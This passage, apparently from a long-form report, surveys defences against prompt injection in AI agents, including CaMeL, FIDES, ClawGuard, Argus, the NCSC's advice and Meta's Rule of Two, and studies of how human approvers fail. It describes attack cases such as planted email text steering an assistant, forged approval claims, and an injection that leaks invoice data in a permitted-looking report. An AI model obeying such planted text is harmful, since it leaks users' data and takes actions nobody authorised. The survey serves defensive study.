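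The revised CaMeL paper reports that the assistant completed 77 percent of the 97 tasks with the design and 84 percent without it, a difference of about seven tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL's attack success rate on the same benchmark as near zero in *AgentDyn*.

The design also costs more to run because each extraction requires another call to a model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such defences use more tokens than ones that only make an attack less likely. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller, cheaper model as the extractor, since extracting a value is easier than writing a plan. That model could run on the user's computer, so that the company supplying the planner never receives the user's documents.

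### How often the user has to approve something

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that comparisons like 77 against 84 percent are unfair to the protected design because the protected assistant gets no help from the user, while the unprotected one may do anything. In practice, many unprotected assistants have to ask before they act. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks programmers to approve any tool call that does more than read.

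One proposed measure, TCR@k, counts the tasks an assistant completes with at most k approvals. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from 2025. An assistant that had to ask before every consequential action, such as sending a message, completed 24.3 percent of tasks without any approval. FIDES, a Microsoft design related to CaMeL, completed 50.1 percent. Across all the tasks they completed, the first assistant needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

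No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a user would approve every legitimate action, and counted approvals only for completed tasks. They warn that people who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. Fewer requests should reduce this problem, but the tests didn't measure how well users would judge the remaining ones.

The same team built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies in advance and can avoid steps that would need approval. It completed 59.1 percent of the tasks without any approvals. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action, so an email containing ten jobs needs only one approval. This is convenient, but riskier if the email contains text the user can't see, because the approval then covers the hidden instructions too.

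### When the plan depends on what is read

If Marta asks her assistant to deal with the morning's mail, nobody can write the program in advance, because one message may need a reply, another a meeting and a third a change to a supplier's record. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final reply would solve it whatever the stored data contain, and *data dependent* otherwise, as Marta's request is.

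CaMeL's planner can prepare for a few foreseeable cases by writing conditions into the program, but it can't respond to cases those conditions don't cover. Because the planner is kept away from untrusted text, it also misses useful instructions. If a note in a shared folder tells staff to use the new order template, the planner would still plan to use the old one.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, relaxes this separation. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does, but untrusted results stay hidden in named variables. It can open a variable if necessary, but the planner's context then counts as untrusted, and the policy may block later actions.

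FIDES can also ask the extractor a question with a limited set of answers. The planner needs only a yes or no to find out whether any of three emails requests a meeting. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no leaves little room for new instructions. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight categories carries at most three. A stranger could still cause an unwanted meeting, because the extractor also takes the meeting's details from the email.

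Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. This table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. "Checks only" means an ordinary assistant with labels and policies but no hidden variables.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are data dependent | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Checks only | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
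| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES lost much less than the assistant with checks alone in three of the four settings, though it still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected assistant. Some failures were mistakes that a better model might avoid, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent. Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids, so a stronger model wouldn't help.

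None of the attacks in the test succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected assistant. But the researchers labeled a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would label its data correctly.

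The formal guarantee for FIDES also leaves some leaks possible. It guarantees that if the steps of one run were applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the public parts of the results would be identical. The run therefore doesn't copy secrets into public places, but a secret may still influence which steps the assistant takes. If the assistant emails Paul only when a confidential budget is overspent, Paul learns something from receiving the email, whatever it contains. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would rule this out, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read anything secret.

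### Can open-ended assistants work this way?

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes designs like CaMeL look more practical than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan partway through, though Costa and colleagues found more using a broader definition. Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, averaging about seven steps compared with three and a half in AgentDojo. Every AgentDyn task requires a new plan partway through and includes a helpful instruction the assistant needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying.

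CaMeL's usefulness fell sharply on AgentDyn. Other defences also did badly, because attacks still succeeded or the assistant could no longer do its work. The researchers judged that none of the nine defences in the main comparison was good enough for real use.

Every AgentDyn task needs replanning, so the benchmark measures how CaMeL handles such tasks but not how common they are in practice. A company could count how many of its employees' requests in a month have predictable steps, like "Send Paul the drawing," and how many don't, like "deal with the morning's mail." A protected assistant could handle the predictable requests automatically and ask for approval on the rest.

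Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL incompatible with assistants that choose their tools as they go. Their alternative, ClawGuard, lets the assistant keep working this way but derives rules from the user's request before any tool runs. The rules cover the commands, files and internet addresses the task may involve. Once the user confirms them, the software checks every tool call against the rules. In tests with five models, ClawGuard stopped all the AgentDojo attacks, but the models resisted at least 93 percent without it. On attacks hidden in add-on "skill" files, it raised the average share resisted from 57 to 87 percent.

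Another approach puts the checks in the operating system. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that CaMeL can't be added to an existing assistant without rebuilding the software that runs its tools. Their system, Argus, is easier to adopt. It monitors what the assistant's programs do to files and network connections, compares this with the user's request, and stops only the offending program. Across four models, it blocked an average of 74.1 percent of attacks, and the assistants remained almost as useful on harmless tasks.

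### Who writes the labels and policies?

In a passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble getting such policies right himself.

Costa and colleagues use two general rules: a consequential action may run only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues think rules like these are enough for most tools. If they are right, an employee like Marta would never write a policy, but somebody would still have to label each data source and decide which actions count as consequential.

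CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so a program may do an hour's work and then fail at the last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. Their software converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and tests the map against rules about order. For Marta's company, one such rule might be

A[¬change U confirm],

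meaning that on all paths (A), no change to bank details happens until (U) somebody has confirmed it. If the program breaks a rule, the software finds a path that breaks it and asks the planner for a repair. The map simplifies loops, so the check may also reject some safe programs.

### Simpler designs

A company whose assistant has a narrow job may not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an assistant has read it. Two are the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program. The table shows the other four.

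| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
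| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

Cline's issue-sorting bot could have used a version of map-reduce. A model without tools would read one issue at a time and return one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code would apply the label.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building assistants for specific jobs. That is good advice for a bot that sorts complaints or looks up orders, but it is harder to follow for a company that has bought one assistant for all its office work.

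### Checking an independent record

Some policies work without tracking where a value came from. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that help run computer networks. These assistants read support tickets, alerts and logs, any of which may contain false claims, such as a note that a manager has approved a change. Before any change to the network's configuration, ordinary code looks for a matching approval in a separate system that the attacker can't edit. The approval must name the same tool, device and change, and the current time must fall within the approved period.

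The benchmark has 80 attack scenarios, 10 scenarios in which the change really was approved, and 40 harmless ones. The researchers ran it on three small open-weight models, which gave 240 attack trials and 30 trials with an approved change.

| Protection | Unsafe actions in the attack trials | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
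| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| A second model call as judge | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on the configuration tool | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 100% |

The ban was nearly as safe as the record check, but it also kept the assistant from making approved changes. The result of zero is not very surprising, because no attack scenario included a genuine approval and the code refuses any change without one. It confirms that the check worked as designed with models that usually obeyed the attacker. Newer models would probably obey the attacker less often, even without protection. Each scenario involved only one tool call, so the benchmark doesn't cover attacks that build up over several steps.

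At Marta's company, the equivalent would be a record in the accounts department that somebody had called the supplier. The software would not change bank details without that record, whether the supplier's letter was forged or genuine.

### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced the release of parts of FIDES to developers as an experimental, optional feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers label their data sources, and the software tracks the labels and checks each tool call. The software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes protection without warning. Microsoft asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

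Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. The support covers only some of the tools for working with GitHub. The GitHub connector can now label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. That is a sensible start, but an employee may copy outside text into a private project, where it would be wrongly labeled as trusted.

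The same post shows how labels can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to answer his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

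Google has borrowed part of CaMeL for its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that approves or rejects each action the assistant proposes. This model receives information about the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud describes the same checker in Chrome's automatic browsing for businesses. But Chrome's planner still reads untrusted pages, which can change its plan, and the checker is itself a model that may make mistakes.

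Chrome also has some deterministic rules. One allows the assistant to open an address the model wrote only if it is a known public address. This rule targets the weakness that PromptArmor exploited in Rovo.

The Microsoft releases are experimental, and Chrome uses only part of the idea. None of them prevents a stranger's email from changing Microsoft 365 Copilot's plan.

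## The UK cyber agency's advice to limit what the assistant may do

A company that can't rebuild its assistant around a design like CaMeL still has to decide what to connect to it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, addressed that decision in a paper published on 8 December 2025 that compares prompt injection with SQL injection. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote the paper. He had noticed that many security professionals with website experience assumed the two problems were alike, and he considers that assumption dangerous. SQL injection has a complete fix, and a developer who expects one for prompt injection may build a system that is unsafe without one.

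### The argument

David C's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A database engine processes commands and data differently, which is why parameterised queries work.
2. A language model has no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to prefer authorised instructions all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
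4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and the model is an "inherently confusable deputy".
5. Developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

The claim about databases is correct, but websites were slow to adopt the fix. David C recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because few sites had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

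The claim about language models is true of the ones on sale, but not of every possible model. *ASIDE* changes the model so that a word in a document is represented by different numbers from the same word in an instruction. The software decides which words count as instructions, so text in a document can't gain that status by imitating a marker. The researchers compared this design with ordinary versions of the same small models, which had only markers and an explanatory prompt. On four sets of indirect attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1 and from 45 to 36. None of the training examples contained attacks, so the improvement came from the design. But these rates still fall far short of a database's guarantee, because nothing forces the model to treat words as data even when they are marked that way from the start.

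A mathematical result from June 2026 supports David C's conclusion for ordinary models. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could tell from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

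½ × (1 − TV),

where TV measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1 percent of the time. Overlap is certain for single words, because "the" occurs in instructions and data alike. For the numbers deeper in the model, which also reflect context, the researchers assume some overlap and don't prove it. They also exclude systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which outside software authorises the tool calls. The result therefore concerns one family of designs, not language models as such. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise treats the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

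Even a perfect separation would leave some risk. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the assistant can't check this, and a true email and a false one look identical, it pays with the same probability p in both cases. It makes a mistake with probability p when the claim is false and 1 − p when it is true. These probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Checking the claim against a record the sender can't edit avoids this trade-off. The researchers acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how often such indistinguishable cases occur, which depends on what the assistant can verify.

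A human clerk without access to the approval records would be in the same position. So the tendency to obey text from the wrong person comes from how current models work, and a different design might remove it, but any system that acts on claims it can't check can still be misled by a plausible lie. David C says there is "a good chance" of never having a proper fix, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

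### Assume the attacker holds the tools

David C advises assuming that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the connected tools. If the company couldn't tolerate that damage, it should restrict the tools or not use a language model for the job.

Suppose Marta's company wants a customer-service assistant that reads messages from customers logged in to its website, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses, pays refunds and sends email. The company has 5,000 recent orders averaging €180 (all these figures are invented). If the refund tool accepts any order and any amount up to the price paid, the worst case is a loss of 5,000 × €180 = €900,000. If ordinary code limits the tool to the logged-in customer's own orders and caps each refund at €20, the model is just as easy to mislead, but a dishonest customer with three orders can take only €60.

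The company also has to consider the tools together, as with the lethal trifecta, because an attacker who could both look up orders and send email could steal the customer list.

This rule ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. That makes sense for losses the company couldn't survive or reverse, particularly if an attacker can keep trying. For small losses, the company also needs to know how often they would occur.

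### Four groups of measures

David C sorts his recommendations into awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. Awareness comes first because many experienced web developers don't yet understand the problem, and some courses on building AI systems don't cover it. The people who manage a company's risks also need to know that no product will remove this risk.

He thinks the most important step in design is understanding that the model is inherently confusable. So he advises designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit the system's actions, rather than just trying to keep hostile text away from the model. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that permission controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

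To make attacks harder, developers can mark outside text as data. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Detectors trained on examples can also fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a clause claiming authority that the user might not have given. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out those emails. They received only the email, so they could not check the claim against what the user had authorised.

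The company should log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. Failed calls are especially useful because attackers usually have to refine their methods. An attacker who needed as many attempts as the LLMail-Inject teams did would leave dozens of traces for a security team to find, but far fewer if they practised on a separate account or a copy of the system. A full log is also a new store of private data that the company has to protect.

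Training a model to resist attacks may make monitoring harder for a company that relies on the model to flag them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models 4,300 hostile emails from the contest and asked for summaries that flagged suspicious content. Neither model sent the email the attackers wanted. The ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8 percent of the attacks, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection, flagged 54.6 percent.

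### Two rules for permissions

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If the company wouldn't let a stranger use a tool, the assistant shouldn't have that tool while it reads the stranger's email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead considers how three properties combine: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an assistant should have at most two of these in one session, meaning one continuous context. If a job needs all three, a person must approve the actions or the company must have some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers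 theft, and extends it to harmful changes.

The table applies both rules to the pump company's assistant, taking each function separately. A reply to a customer counts as external communication.

| Function | Privileges fall to the writer's | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from the public manual | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tell a customer where her own order is | Allowed | Needs approval |
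| Change the delivery address on her order | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Refund up to €20 for a damaged parcel | Allowed if customers can claim it themselves online | Needs approval |
| Refund a larger amount | Not allowed | Needs approval |
| Search other customers' complaints and suggest a repair | Not allowed | Needs approval |
| Summarise a complaint for staff, using their private notes | Not allowed | Allowed if the assistant can't send or change anything |
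| Send email to anyone, without access to any records | Not allowed | Allowed |

The Rule of Two is too strict about order status, which the customer can already see on the website. It also doesn't restrict email enough, because an assistant with no private data could still send phishing messages in the company's name. Meta acknowledges that its rule isn't sufficient against spam or false answers.

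Falling privileges are too strict for the staff summary. The customer isn't allowed to read the notes, but she never receives the summary. The rule also becomes severe when the assistant reads text by several people. If P(w) is the set of things writer w may do, the cautious version for two writers leaves only

P(w₁) ∩ P(w₂).

Two customers are each allowed to see only their own order. After reading messages from both, the assistant couldn't look up either order.

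This rule can also be too loose, because it depends on the software correctly identifying who wrote the text. If a customer pastes in a letter from someone else, the software will treat the whole message as hers, and the letter's author gets her privileges. A stranger who has stolen her password gets them too.

The company could use falling privileges for any task a customer can trigger alone, and prepare staff summaries in a separate session that can't send or change anything. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. For example, the assistant might check a delivery firm's website for delays, then lose access to the web and email before it opens the company's records. Text from the website could still make the summary wrong, but the assistant could no longer send the records out.

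### What an approver needs to see

Human approval makes the Rule of Two workable for many jobs. At the pump company, the approver has to be an employee, because the customer may be the attacker. The employee also needs enough information to recognise a bad request.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the assistant to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which the assistant then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name looks normal. The reason to refuse is how the assistant made the file several steps earlier.

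The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
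| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version repeated the user's limits word for word, showed the exact action as the software had recorded it, stated what that action and the earlier steps would do together, and linked this statement to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

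Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the test were unsafe, and an employee who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert. Careful review would also take an employee about 1 hour and 50 minutes a day for 200 replies at 33 seconds each.

### Approval out of habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that people stop reading approval requests. Claude Code is the company's coding assistant. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A model used as an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

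Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with that check. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which took 113 people without software backgrounds through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged each action separately let through about 40 percent of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 percent. The higher share of excessive actions may be much of the reason for the difference, since they made up more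 than a third of the total, while each of Anthropic's sessions contained a single dangerous command.

A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. This group let through about 60 percent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Asking users to write their own policies is therefore a poor substitute for sensible limits set by the company.

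*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review AI-written code in their ordinary work. As they approved more of it, they left 28 percent fewer comments, which suggests less careful reading, though some of the change may be justified trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the assistant act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

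People will read a request for approval if it seems worth their attention. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, though some of those rejections presumably concern quality rather than safety. The pump company should therefore use ordinary code to enforce routine limits and ask employees to approve a few consequential actions, such as large refunds.

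### The case for accepting more risk

OpenAI agrees with the NCSC that the problem may be permanent. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after David C's paper, is about an assistant that operates a web browser. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But the company expects the risk to keep falling. It has trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, and trains new versions of the assistant against the attacks it finds.

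People can also be deceived, and companies still let them handle money. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility to users, when it is OpenAI's job to find a technical fix. Assistants also differ from people in that a text that works on one copy may work on thousands at once, while a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

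The comparison is more useful as a guide to design. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) points out that companies expect customers to mislead their service staff, so their systems limit how much any employee can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the same job and giving the assistant the same ones. This is close to David C's advice, though OpenAI takes a more optimistic view of what assistants should be allowed to do.

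Falling attack success rates strengthen the optimistic case. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated check on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. The attacks had also been developed against an older model. Willison would like more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep private data and tools that could do harm away from the assistant.

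*The Economist* suggested in 2025 that developers should build in safety margins, as Victorian engineers did because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison replied that in security "99% is a failing grade". The analogy is imperfect because an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest part of a system. But Willison's standard is too strict for a capped refund, since a company can afford to lose €20 occasionally, just as shops put up with some theft.

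Strict limits also take away much of what people want from an assistant. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. Its security chief said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and involved some loss of function. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that withholding even one important email can make a task impossible.

The optimists are right about small or reversible losses. For large payments, changes to bank details and the release of confidential files, David C's rule is the better guide, because one successful attack can do more harm than years of convenience can make up for. A low attack success rate justifies letting the assistant prepare these actions, but not letting it complete them alone.

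### What the law requires

The NCSC's paper is advice, and David C aligns it with TS 104 223, a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The guidance on agents that the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued in May 2026 is also voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a further warning that problems are harder to notice when agents act faster than people can review.

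Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for systems used in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

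One of David C's examples is a system that scores job applications, which an applicant might mislead with hidden text in a CV. Article 15 should cover such a system from the new date. It probably won't cover the pump company's assistant, since answering customers and paying small refunds are not normally high-risk uses under the Act. But EU data protection law already requires the company to keep its customers' personal data secure, whether a person or an assistant handles it.
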